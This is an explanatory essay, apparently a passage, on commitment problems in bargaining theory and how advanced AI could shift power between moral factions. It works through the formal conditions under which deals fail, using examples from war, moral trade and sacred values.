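# Commitment problems when advanced AI shifts power between moral factions

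## What is a commitment problem, and how can it arise between moral factions?

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both prefer a deal to a conflict, but the deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. The idea comes from the study of war, where it helps explain why states fight even though fighting leaves both worse off. More recently, writers on the long-term future have begun to apply it to advanced AI, which could quickly shift power between groups that disagree about what a good future looks like.

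### Why fighting is a puzzle

Wars are costly, and the people who start them usually know it. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that a theory of war has to begin from this fact. If two sides can foresee roughly how a war would go, they could agree on a settlement that reflects the odds and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. The theory has to explain why they fight instead.

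Suppose two groups, A and B, dispute something worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, but the fight destroys 20% of the value, so the winner collects 80. On average, A can expect 48 from a fight (60% of 80) and B can expect 32 (40% of 80). Both sides therefore do better than fighting under any peaceful division that gives A more than 48 and B more than 32. These divisions, in which A gets between 48 and 68, are called the bargaining range. The range includes a 60–40 split in A's favor and also an even split, although A is the stronger side.

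Let *p* be A's chance of winning and *d* the share of the total value that a fight destroys. A will refuse any share below *p*(1 − *d*), and B will refuse any share below (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These minimums add up to 1 − *d*, which leaves *d* to bargain over, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. Fearon's version subtracts a separate cost for each side, which puts the limits on A's share at *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. With costs of 12 and 8, it gives the same range, 48 to 68.

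The result rests on three assumptions. Both sides accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know it exactly. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. And the stakes can be divided finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. Under these conditions, the fact that one side expected to gain from a war doesn't explain why it happened. Suppose A holds only 30 at present. It would expect to gain from a fight worth 48, but it would gain more from an agreement that gave it 55, and B would rather keep 45 in peace than expect 32 from a war. An explanation of the war therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing.

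One of the three candidates Fearon considers is private information, where each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. If A and B both felt sure of winning, each would expect 80 from a fight, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each side gains by bluffing. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing account of how Japan meant to win might have spoiled the plan.

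Another candidate is that the stakes cannot be split. Fearon mentions abortion in domestic politics and the question of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, but he finds this explanation less compelling. Parties can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. (Whether moral stakes divide as easily as contracts do is a harder matter.)

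The remaining possibility is a commitment problem, where a deal can fail even when both sides know the odds and could divide the prize.

### The rising side's promise

Suppose A and B settle on 60–40, but both know that in ten years A's chance of winning a fight will have dropped from 60% to 20%, making A the declining side and B the rising side. A fight would then be worth only 16 to A. B could break the agreement and demand nearly 84, and A would do better to accept than to fight.

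A can foresee this. If most of the value lies in the years after the shift, A is in effect choosing between a fight today, worth 48, and a peace that will end up worth little more than 16. Fearon's model assumes that a victory now would settle the matter permanently, and on that assumption A fights. Both sides would have preferred a permanent 60–40 split, which would have given A 60 instead of 48 and B 40 instead of 32. B would gladly promise such a split but can't make the promise binding, because in ten years B will have the power to break it and much to gain by doing so.

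B could try to compensate A in advance by letting A have everything until the shift comes. This works if the early years hold enough of the value, if the shift is small, or if fighting would be very damaging. When A's expected decline is too large relative to the damage from war, even giving A all of the early value isn't enough. The political scientist Robert Powell later generalized this condition.

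Preventive action is costly action that an actor takes now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon thinks a declining power that strikes first usually does so because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a future attack, as people often assume. His argument doesn't require anyone to be mistaken or malicious. In his model, each side understands the other's motives completely, and both would like to avoid the costs of war.

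Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, especially what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it. The promise was therefore hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks this problem, in combination with other causes, made German leaders much more willing to risk war, and he suspects the same is true of most cases in which leaders have had such fears.

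A concession can also shift power itself. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Giving them up would have strengthened the Soviet position in the next round of bargaining. Fearon also notes that a rising side may benefit from giving away some of its new strength if that prevents an attack.

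### Moral factions and moral trade

This argument doesn't require the parties to be states or the prize to be land. A moral faction is a group that acts together, at least loosely, to make its moral view shape the future. It may be a movement, a party, a company, a state or a set of AI systems. Most real factions also want money and safety, so the label describes only one of their aims.

Such groups often have something to gain from each other. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) gives the example of two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. Both colleagues think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead, and each regards the world as better for it. A moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better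 by the moral views of both parties. (Ord's definition also includes deals in which one side gains only in self-interest.) The wasted campaign money is like the destruction in a war, because both sides lose it by fighting and a deal can save it.

Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle. Rebecca and Christopher can complete their deal in an afternoon, but he also describes one with no natural end, in which Paul gives up meat and Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight global poverty in return. For such arrangements he suggests regular checks, legal penalties, or money in escrow, which a party would forfeit by breaking the deal. He adds in a footnote that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, may have particular difficulty with trust. Under most forms of consequentialism, it would be wrong for them to keep their side of the bargain if there were no enforcement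 and they had no reputation to lose, so even a sincere and public-spirited moral faction can be risky to trade with.

The largest proposed trades concern the far future. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes one in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In its hypothetical society, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its own kind of utopia while the utilitarians settled all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

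Suppose the majority is much stronger today, but both groups expect the utilitarians to be stronger in twenty years. The majority could give up its claim to the other galaxies in exchange for a promise that the Milky Way will stay as it is. But once the utilitarians were strong enough to take the Milky Way too, they would have a reason to do so by their own moral view, since they could put its hundred billion or more stars to better use. The temptation might be small, because the Milky Way is a tiny part of the whole and they would lose something in a fight. A promise is more likely to last when keeping it requires little sacrifice. If the division were more even, the majority would have more cause to worry, and it might prefer to act while it was still stronger.

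### Advanced AI and the missing court

People solve much of this problem with contracts and courts. A lender doesn't have to rely on the borrower still wanting to pay in ten years, because a court can enforce the loan. The question is whether anything similar would make moral factions keep their promises during the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work, research and strategy that people do now.

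The main worry is that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can impose its preferred outcomes and keep that position. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought, argues that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give such an advantage to one person or a small group, not only to a state. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China share future resources. No more powerful body could enforce the deal. If one side became confident that it could take most of the resources by defecting, it would have a strong reason to do so, and the usual deterrents of sanctions and a damaged reputation would no longer matter much to it.

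A party or company inside one country can commit more credibly, because courts can enforce its agreements. But courts can only bind a faction that is weaker than the state that backs them, and a faction with a decisive strategic advantage would not be weaker than that state.

The parties also can't rely on the prospect of future dealings, which sustains many unwritten agreements. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated encounters don't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. A faction that loses to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage may likewise be unable to retaliate.

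A declining faction that does not trust its rival's promises can fight or attempt lock-in before it loses power. Fighting might mean war between states, sabotage, or a seizure of power inside one country. Lock-in means fixing terms, rules or control so that they are very hard to change later, even for a stronger opponent. For example, a faction that still held a majority might write its moral view into a constitution that is nearly impossible to amend, or into the AI systems that will run important institutions.

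Lock-in can happen without violence and look like ordinary lawmaking. It can still destroy value, for instance by making a mistake permanent, so the cost *d* covers a forced lock-in as well as a fight. Forethought lists early lock-in among the things that could keep humanity from a very good future even if nearly everyone later wanted one. But if both sides accept the terms, lock-in can also save a bargain that would otherwise collapse, because it gives A and B the terms they lacked, which a stronger party cannot undo.

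### How far earlier work goes

The application of these ideas to moral factions is recent, and no single literature covers it. It combines a mechanism from political science, the idea of trade between views from moral philosophy, and the prospect of a sudden and lasting shift in power from writing on AI. The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* extends the argument from nations to a world with several powerful AI systems, and adds that parties who can't make binding agreements also waste resources on arms races and monitoring each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. Neither work starts from moral disagreement.

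In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) imagines two factions racing to be the first to control an AI with general human-like abilities. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it, even if most wild habitats disappear. The winner decides what happens to wild nature. If each side is equally likely to win, each has an expected payoff of 50 out of a possible 100. If the welfarists agreed to spare the species and landscapes that the ecologists care about most, each side might get about 60 for certain.

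Tomasik cites Fearon only for the point that a suitable bargain exists, with shares that roughly follow each side's chance of winning. He never names the commitment problem, but he describes several parts of it. He observes that the future distribution of power need not match today's distribution of opinion, and that people can sometimes foresee the direction of change. For example, he thinks concern for animals is very likely to grow. He therefore advises a growing movement not to settle early for too little. He compares it to a start-up that turns down a buyer in the hope of a better price, but grants that the gamble can fail, as it did for Groupon after it refused $5.75 billion from Google.

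That is sound advice for a rising faction, but a declining faction has reason to fear it. If the movement waits, its opponents face worse terms every year, and if it settles now, they have to wonder whether it will reopen the deal when it is stronger. Tomasik doesn't consider the problem from the opponents' side. He comes closest when he discusses enforcement. He writes that peaceful societies have markets, contracts and law to maintain compromises, but that AI development is more of a "wild west", and that compromises are hardest to maintain if one faction ends up in control of everything and has no opposition left.

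## When does a shift in power make a deal impossible?

A rising faction can sometimes keep the peace by compensating the declining one before power shifts. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) worked out how large a shift has to be before no such payment is enough. Powell (2006) used this result in *War as a Commitment Problem* to explain several kinds of war.

### The most a rising side can promise

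In Powell's model, two sides divide a stream of benefits rather than a single prize. The stream is worth 1 in each period, and could be a country's yearly tax revenue, for example. The sides can split each period's benefits however they like, but neither can bind itself to a future split. Either side can also use force, in which case the winner permanently takes the whole stream, less the share *d* that the fight destroys.

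The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the later years matter. If δ is 0.95, benefits next year count for 95% as much as the same benefits now, and benefits the year after count for about 90%. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20, times one year's benefits.

As before, A is the declining side and B the rising side, but *p* now stands for B's chance of winning. Suppose *p* is 30% this year and 80% from next year on, and a fight destroys 20% of the value. If A fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning a stream worth 16, so its expected payoff is 11.2. B has to offer at least that much to keep the peace.

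B can give A all of this year's benefits, which are worth 1, and promise it a share of later benefits. But from next year B could expect 12.8 from a fight (80% of 16), so it would never settle for less. That leaves at most 7.2 of the later benefits for A, worth 6.84 today. With this year's benefits, B's best credible offer is 7.84, far below the 11.2 A can expect from fighting now. So A fights, although both sides would have preferred a binding split of 12 for A and 8 for B.

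For the general case, let *p*<sub>0</sub> be B's chance of winning now and *p*<sub>1</sub> its chance next year. A prefers to fight if

(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ)].

On the left is what A can secure by force today. On the right is the whole of this year's benefits, plus whatever part of the later stream B could not secure by force. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

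(1 − *d*)(δ*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) > *d*.

The left side now measures how much more B can secure by force if A waits, and the right side is the value that peace saves. Bargaining fails when the shift over one period is larger than the saving. In the example, the shift is 0.37 and the saving is 0.2.

If both sides are very patient, so that δ is close to 1, the condition becomes (1 − *d*)Δ > *d*, where Δ is the rise in B's chance of winning. The shift that rules out a deal is then anything above *d*/(1 − *d*):

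| Share of value a fight destroys (*d*) | Rise in B's chance of winning above which no deal can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| 0.1 | about 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | none |

When a fight would destroy half of everything, no shift is large enough to fail the test, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. At the other end of the table, where using power destroys little, even a modest shift can fail it. This matters for lock-in, which may destroy far less than a war. A faction could have reason to entrench its terms if doing so would destroy 5% of the total value and it expected its rival's chances to rise by six percentage points.

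Adding up what the two sides can claim gives the same result. In the example, A can secure 11.2 now and B can secure 12.8 next year, which is worth 12.16 today. These claims total more than 23, but the stream is worth only 20, so no division can satisfy both. Powell proves that when the two claims exceed the total, every outcome of the bargaining involves some waste, regardless of who makes the offers or in what order.

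Patience can make a deal harder to reach when power shifts. If A is patient, it cares less about this year's payment and more about the many years in which B will be stronger. In many other strategic problems, patience helps people cooperate. If two parties meet repeatedly under the same conditions, the benefits of future cooperation can outweigh a quick gain from cheating. Powell points out that his condition can never hold in such a setting, because the balance of power never changes.

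### Temporary weakness and surprise attacks

The shift can come from the end of a temporary advantage as well as from steady growth. One of Powell's examples is Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, in which a rich elite finds it worthwhile to overthrow a government of the poor majority only in bad economic times. The majority would like to buy off the elite with low taxes. But it can't set taxes below zero, so a single year's concession may not be enough, and when the economy recovers it will have good reason to raise taxes again. The elite therefore stages a coup while it can. In Fearon's later work on civil wars, rebels face a similar choice. They fight when the government is briefly weak because they expect it to recover and take back whatever regional control it has conceded.

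A shift can also come from the advantage of striking first. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f*, and being attacked first lowers it by *f*. A side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the opportunity to attack first, which amounts to a shift of 2*f*. Powell finds that patient sides cannot keep any peaceful division if 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If *d* is 0.2, any *f* above 0.125 is enough, even if neither side expects to grow stronger.

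### Does a slower shift help?

Powell's condition compares fighting now with waiting one more period. Many shifts in power take longer than a year, which gives B more time to compensate A. The same steps yield a condition for a gradual shift, but the formula below and the figures calculated from it are not Powell's.

Suppose B's chance of winning rises evenly from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>T</sub> over *T* years and then stays there. At most, B can let A have all the benefits during those years. After that, B will insist on at least what it could get by fighting, which is a share *p*<sub>T</sub>(1 − *d*) of the stream. No deal can hold if A's expected gain from fighting at once is greater than all this, which works out as

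(1 − *d*)(δ<sup>T</sup>*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) > *d*.

When *T* = 1, this is Powell's condition again. With the same rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and *d* = 0.2, A can secure 56% of the total value by fighting at once.

| Length of the rise | δ | Left side of the condition (a deal fails above 0.2) | Most that B can credibly promise A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.37 | 39% of total value | No deal can hold |
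| 10 years | 0.95 | 0.14 | 62% | A deal is possible |
| 10 years | 0.99 | 0.34 | 42% | No deal can hold |

Spreading the shift over ten years makes a deal possible if δ is 0.95, but not if it is 0.99, because what B gives A during the transition is worth much less to a patient A. At a δ of 0.95, the first ten years account for 40% of the value of the whole stream, so giving A everything in those years is a large concession. At 0.99, they account for less than 10%.

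For a deal to be possible in this example, the rise would have to take at least 8 years if δ is 0.95, 38 years if it is 0.99, and 375 years if it is 0.999. If A didn't discount at all, only the total size of the shift would matter, and a rise of 0.5 would rule out a deal however long it took. A faction that cares as much about the distant future as about the present is close to this position, though it may still discount a little because the future it hopes for might never arrive. Such a faction would gain little from a generous settlement that lasted only as long as the transition.

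Looking at one year at a time would miss this problem, because in the ten-year case B's chance of winning rises by only 0.05 a year, far below the single-step rise of 0.25 that rules out a deal between patient sides. Krainin (2015) derives a condition under which relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. For example, if power hardly changes for some years and then shifts quickly, the declining side can benefit from peace at first and fight just before the quick shift.

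These results bear on a doubt that Powell himself raised. In his 2004 article, he repeats an earlier suggestion that differences in economic growth shift military power too little to cause war in this way, though he adds that plausible numbers are hard to find for so simple a model. He later grants in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the shifts his condition requires may seem implausibly large, and notes that a side hit by an economic shock could protect its position by spending a larger share of its remaining resources on arms. The objection applies more strongly to governments that think a few years ahead than to a faction with very long horizons.

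The evidence that real conflicts follow this pattern is uneven. Powell finds the best statistical support in American state legislatures, where a few seats can transfer control and parties that expected to lose control have sometimes entrenched their policies first. He concedes that we can learn little from this about places with weak institutions, where it is less clear what would make power shift so quickly.

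The case is more indirect for civil wars. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Fearon doubts that ignorance of the other side's strength could keep a war going that long, because both sides learn a lot in the first few years of fighting. He and David Laitin examined 30 randomly chosen civil wars and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the war ending. Powell takes this as a sign that an outside party can shift the balance between two others very quickly by changing its allegiance, which two-sided models leave out. He considers it an open question how important shifting power is overall.

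### When a deal is possible but still fails

A deal must fail if the condition holds. Otherwise, some set of promises could keep the peace, but the two sides may not arrive at it.

Whether a deal is possible depends heavily on who will set the terms after the shift. Powell's condition assumes, in A's favor, that B will claim only what it could get by fighting and leave A the rest. Suppose again that B's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8 in one year, but that a fight would now destroy half of the value. A could secure 35% of the total by fighting at once. If A could dictate terms after the shift, B would accept 40% and leave 60% for A, so A would have no reason to fight. If B dictated terms instead, A would get only 10% in each later year, and one good year before the shift would not make up for that loss unless A was very impatient. A declining side therefore needs some reason to think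 it will still have a say in the terms when it is weaker.

Powell studies a case in which the rising side makes all the offers. The declining side fights if it would lose more by waiting than the rising side can hand over this year. Fighting is thus more likely in hard times, when there is less to hand over. Anything that lets the rising side hand over more in advance makes peace easier, and Powell gives access to capital markets and foreign aid as examples. In the first example, B would need to add 3.4 years' worth of benefits to its best credible offer. It might borrow that much against its future gains, but only from a lender who trusted it to repay.

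Even if power stays the same, peace can cost too much to maintain. In another of Powell's models, both sides have to keep spending on arms to deter an attack. If together they spend a larger share of their resources on this than a war would destroy, at least one of them does better by attacking in the hope of eliminating the threat. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

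Powell also assumes that both sides know how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in the standard models.

### Concessions that shift power

Finland's refusal to give up a few islands in 1939 raised the problem of a concession that itself makes the other side stronger. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that the sides can still avoid war if the concessions can be small enough, even if each one leads to a larger demand.

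In his model, two states bargain over territory. In each round, one of them demands a new division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory the two sides held in the previous round. A state that gives up territory keeps the rest in peace for another round, but it will be weaker when the next demand comes.

If slightly more territory brings only a slightly better chance of winning a war, the state making demands can always find a demand that its opponent is just willing to accept. It prefers this to provoking a war because it keeps what the war would have destroyed. The result is a series of small gains, which Thomas Schelling called salami tactics. The fear that one concession will lead to another is therefore not enough to explain a war.

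Peace doesn't necessarily preserve the weaker side. If small gains in territory greatly improve the odds of winning a war, the larger state gradually takes over all or nearly all of the smaller one. The smaller state does no worse overall than if it had fought at the start, because it keeps some territory in the meantime. But a faction in its position that wanted to protect one part of the future permanently could lose it. If small gains matter less, the two states approach a stable division in which each side's chance of winning roughly matches the share it already holds.

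The peace depends on each concession shifting power only slightly. Controlling the far side of a river or mountain range might bring a sudden military advantage, and winning the seat that gives a party its majority has a similar effect in a legislature. Powell calculated how large such a jump has to be to cause a war between patient states. If the state giving up territory sets the terms, it keeps the value saved by avoiding war, so it can tolerate a jump of up to *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as before. If the state demanding more sets the terms, its opponent gets none of that value, and a jump of any size can cause war.

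Patience can also prevent a deal. In Fearon's model, the more the states care about the future, the less territory they are willing to give up in each round. If they can only transfer it in fixed pieces, a patient state may refuse to give up even the smallest piece. Its opponent must then either accept the existing division or go to war.

Drawing lots for a prize that can't be split works only if the loser accepts the result. Since the loser may fight anyway, Powell treats indivisible stakes as another kind of commitment problem.

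### Shifts that one side chooses

In the cases so far, B grows stronger either without choosing to or through concessions. But a side often grows stronger by choice, for example by building new weapons. It could then ease its rival's fears by agreeing to limit its growth. It might also hold back because it expects its rival to attack if it doesn't.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power between states come from military investment, not economic growth. Their model predicts peace when a rival can see the investment. Kocher explains why in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, using nuclear weapons as an example. A state may need many years to build them, and a stronger rival that knows about the program can attack before they are ready. The state expects this, so it doesn't start the program.

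The prospect of a large shift in power can therefore help keep the peace, because it makes a rival's threat of preventive attack believable. The threat works only if the rival would prefer fighting to accepting the shift, so it may not deter an investment that brings a smaller or slower gain.

A state may build weapons in secret if it thinks it can finish them before its rivals notice. The rivals know this and may attack on suspicion, even when there is no weapons program. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched partly over a suspected nuclear program that didn't exist.

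The political scientist David Lake questioned whether uncertainty was the problem. In a passage quoted in the discussion below Kocher's article, he says that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced Iraq was developing such weapons. If so, the American government was more mistaken than unsure. But it could hardly have held that belief if Iraq's activities had been fully visible and easy to interpret, so the case is still evidence that transparency matters.

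Kocher's further conclusion that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war is too strong. Deterrence requires an identifiable decision that the other side can see and punish before it brings any advantage. A moral movement that grows because people gradually change their minds involves no such decision. Even a slow shift of this kind may still make a deal impossible if the opponent is very patient.

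The finding that secrecy leads to war is compatible with *Peaceful Uncertainty* because the two involve different kinds of uncertainty. Debs and Monteiro's states worry that a rival may already be building weapons in secret. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, the parties have to estimate from known capabilities how power will develop. A side that isn't sure it will decline has less reason to accept the certain losses of a fight.

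### Factions inside one state

The models so far treat each side as a single actor. But the government that decides whether a country goes to war may represent only one faction within it, and may care more about its position at home than about the country's position abroad. Powell shows how this can prevent an agreement that would be good for the country as a whole.

Suppose a country, like A in the first example of the previous section, has a 60% chance of winning a war over something worth 100, and the war would destroy 20% of that value. Any settlement that gave the country between 48 and 68 would be better for both sides than war. Now suppose two factions compete for power in the country. Whichever is in power keeps 80% of what the country holds and has to give the other faction 20% to keep it from rebelling. The governing faction has a 40% chance of staying in power if it makes peace,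 but a 90% chance if it fights and wins.

After a peaceful settlement, the governing faction can expect 44% of whatever the country gets, allowing for the chance that it loses power. After a victory, it can expect 74% of the 80 that remain. Since the chance of victory is 60%, war is worth about 35.5 to this faction. A settlement would have to give the country almost 81 to be worth as much, but the opponent will concede only 68, so the faction chooses war.

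In Powell's general version, *r* is the governing faction's chance of keeping power after a settlement and *r*′ its chance after a victory. The share that goes to the faction out of power is λ, and *p* is now the country's chance of winning the war. No settlement is possible if

*d*[*r*(1 − λ) + (1 − *r*)λ] < *p*(1 − *d*)(*r*′ − *r*)(1 − 2λ).

The condition can hold only if victory improves the government's chances of staying in power. It depends on a shift in power between the two factions at home, so it can hold even if the country's opponent isn't growing stronger. The factions' failure to agree also harms people in another country.

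Both factions would be better off if the opposition could credibly promise to compensate the government for losing power, but once in office the opposition would have no reason to keep that promise. Guaranteeing a larger share to whichever faction is out of power can solve the problem. If that share rises from 20% to 40% in the example, the government needs only 58 from a settlement to prefer peace, and the opposition is willing to concede that much.

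## Does it matter that the stakes are moral and not material?

The models in the previous section describe a stream of benefits that both sides want and can split however they like. Tax revenue fits that description better than a dispute over whether people may farm animals or create digital servants. If moral stakes differ from revenue in these ways, the thresholds in that section may be wrong for moral factions.

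### Drawing lots for a prize that can't be split

Two sides that can't split a prize can still draw lots for it. In the earlier example, a fight over a prize of 100 is worth 48 to A, which has a 60% chance of winning, and 32 to B. A draw that gives A a 60% chance of the whole prize is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Powell points out that both sides would prefer a lottery at the same odds, without the waste, to any wasteful way of settling a dispute. Even a side that enjoys gambling would rather gamble without the damage, so Fearon's assumption that neither side likes risk for its own sake is unnecessary.

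Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. Both parties prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if it gives them about the same chances of winning, but only if the loser can't go to court anyway. Some political scientists give indivisibility a larger role. Ron Hassner, for example, thinks people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Stacie Goddard argues that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it. Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over such things, but he denies that this explains war, since both sides would still prefer a binding lottery to fighting.

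A shift in power undermines a lottery as well as a split. If A's chance of winning a fight later falls to 20%, whoever lost the first draw can demand another at the new odds. A would then have a 20% chance regardless of the first result, which is much worse than the 48 it can expect from fighting today.

Powell's comparison also leaves out how the result came about. An abolitionist invited to draw lots over whether slavery will continue might refuse even at good odds. If they lost the draw, they would have to accept a wrong they had agreed to risk, whereas after losing a fight they could say that they had resisted to the end. A strict consequentialist would dismiss this scruple, because the draw offers the same chance of ending slavery without the losses of a fight, but someone who believes that there are wrongs one must never consent to would take it seriously. People accept elections that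 decide grave questions, but the losers of an election can campaign again in a few years, and the losers of a draw for permanent control of the future could not.

### Minding what the other side does

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc distinguishes moral from ordinary preferences by whose behavior they concern. In one of his examples, a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Neither minds how the other spends the day, and the swap works because they want different things. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong for anyone to eat meat might also gain from a trade with a meat eater, but she would rather everyone agreed with her and there was nothing to trade.

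A faction that only wants to live by its own rules can bargain much as it would over land. If it wants everyone to live by them, it loses something whenever its opponent controls resources, even under a peaceful split. Powell doesn't model this loss, but it is easy to add. Let *h* be the harm to a faction when its opponent controls one unit of resources, divided by the benefit to the faction of controlling that unit itself.

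If *h* is 0.5 for both sides, a 60–40 split is worth 40 to A (60 minus half of 40) and 10 to B (40 minus half of 60). A fight is worth 32 to A and 8 to B, so both still prefer the split, though by less than before. If *h* is 1, the split is worth −20 to B and a fight is worth −16. B now prefers to fight, because most of what the fight destroys would otherwise go to a use B thinks is bad. A lottery that gives B 40% odds doesn't help, since it is also worth −20 to B.

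The bargaining range narrows from *d* to *d*(1 − *h*)/(1 + *h*). If both sides are very patient, a deal becomes impossible when (1 − *d*)Δ is larger than this new width. The figures below use *d* = 0.2.

| How much each side minds the other's control (*h*) | Width of the bargaining range, out of 100 | Rise in the rival's chance of winning above which no deal can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.25 |
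| 0.25 | 12 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | about 7 | about 0.08 |
| 0.75 | about 3 | about 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

So when two factions each regard the other's aims as harmful, a much smaller shift in power is enough to prevent a deal. The table overstates the risk of war, because a real war would also destroy lives and cities that both sides value. A deal can also cover how each side behaves, as well as what it controls. If B can give up the practices that A finds worst without losing much, *h* falls and the range widens again. But A then has to trust B to keep its word inside B's own territory, where violations may be harder to see.

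The two sides can also direct resources to something they both value. In Pelc's formal model, a Democrat and a Republican have $100 each, and each considers a dollar for the other party exactly as bad as a dollar for their own is good. No division of the money between the parties can please both, but both gain if all $200 goes to public parks. This deal requires trust even though neither side is growing stronger, because a donor who values a dollar for their party more than a dollar for parks does best by giving to the party while the other donor pays for the parks.

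### How value grows with resources

Some moral views can be almost satisfied with a small amount of resources, while on others, more resources are always better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls a view linear if twice the resources produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is usually linear, since twice as many equally happy people have twice the total wellbeing.

A view that is easy to satisfy leaves a lot of room for a deal. Suppose A gets 90% of everything it could want from the first tenth of the resources, and B values resources linearly. If A takes a tenth and B takes the rest, each gets 90 out of a possible 100. Even while A is the stronger side, a fight is worth only about 59 to it. But once A's chance of winning has fallen to 20%, B could cut A's share to about 2% of the resources before A would prefer to fight. B would gain 8 and A would lose about 70. Because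 B has so little to gain, a small moral scruple might be enough to stop it, but A is at serious risk if B has none.

Two linear views are harder to reconcile. Each has its own best use for every unit of resources, and anything that goes to one is lost to the other. The exception is what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which satisfies two views at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, and both groups might get more from it than from dividing the resources. Forethought doubts that hybrid goods will often be available to linear views, because the most efficient way to produce value on each view is likely to be very specific.

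A declining faction can't assume that a rival with similar values will be easier to settle with. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think worship is extremely important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same resources, but no act of worship can serve both gods. Either of them could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than with each other, because she wants something else.

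Forethought's pessimism is about the extra value that trade creates. Two linear factions that settled would still save whatever a fight would destroy, so the basic argument for a bargaining range applies to them too, provided neither objects too strongly to the other's aims. Forethought also suggests that linear views may become more common as AI helps people reflect and great wealth satisfies their other wants. If so, factions that could settle easily now may find it harder later, even if the balance of power stays the same.

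Moral stakes also create an opportunity for extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them, without having to defeat him first. Forethought warns that on many views, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out such threats could cancel much of the value of the future. It also doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

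### Payments that backfire

Compensating a declining faction before power shifts can work only if that faction will accept payment. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether people would accept payment for compromising on something they held sacred. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

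The researchers first separated people who opposed a compromise from "moral absolutists," who rejected it no matter how large the benefit. About 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and 54% of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of refugees to return. Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with the students, the basic version created a Palestinian state but required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In another version, Israel would also pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the last version, Israel instead declared that it was giving up what it believed to be its sacred right to the West Bank.

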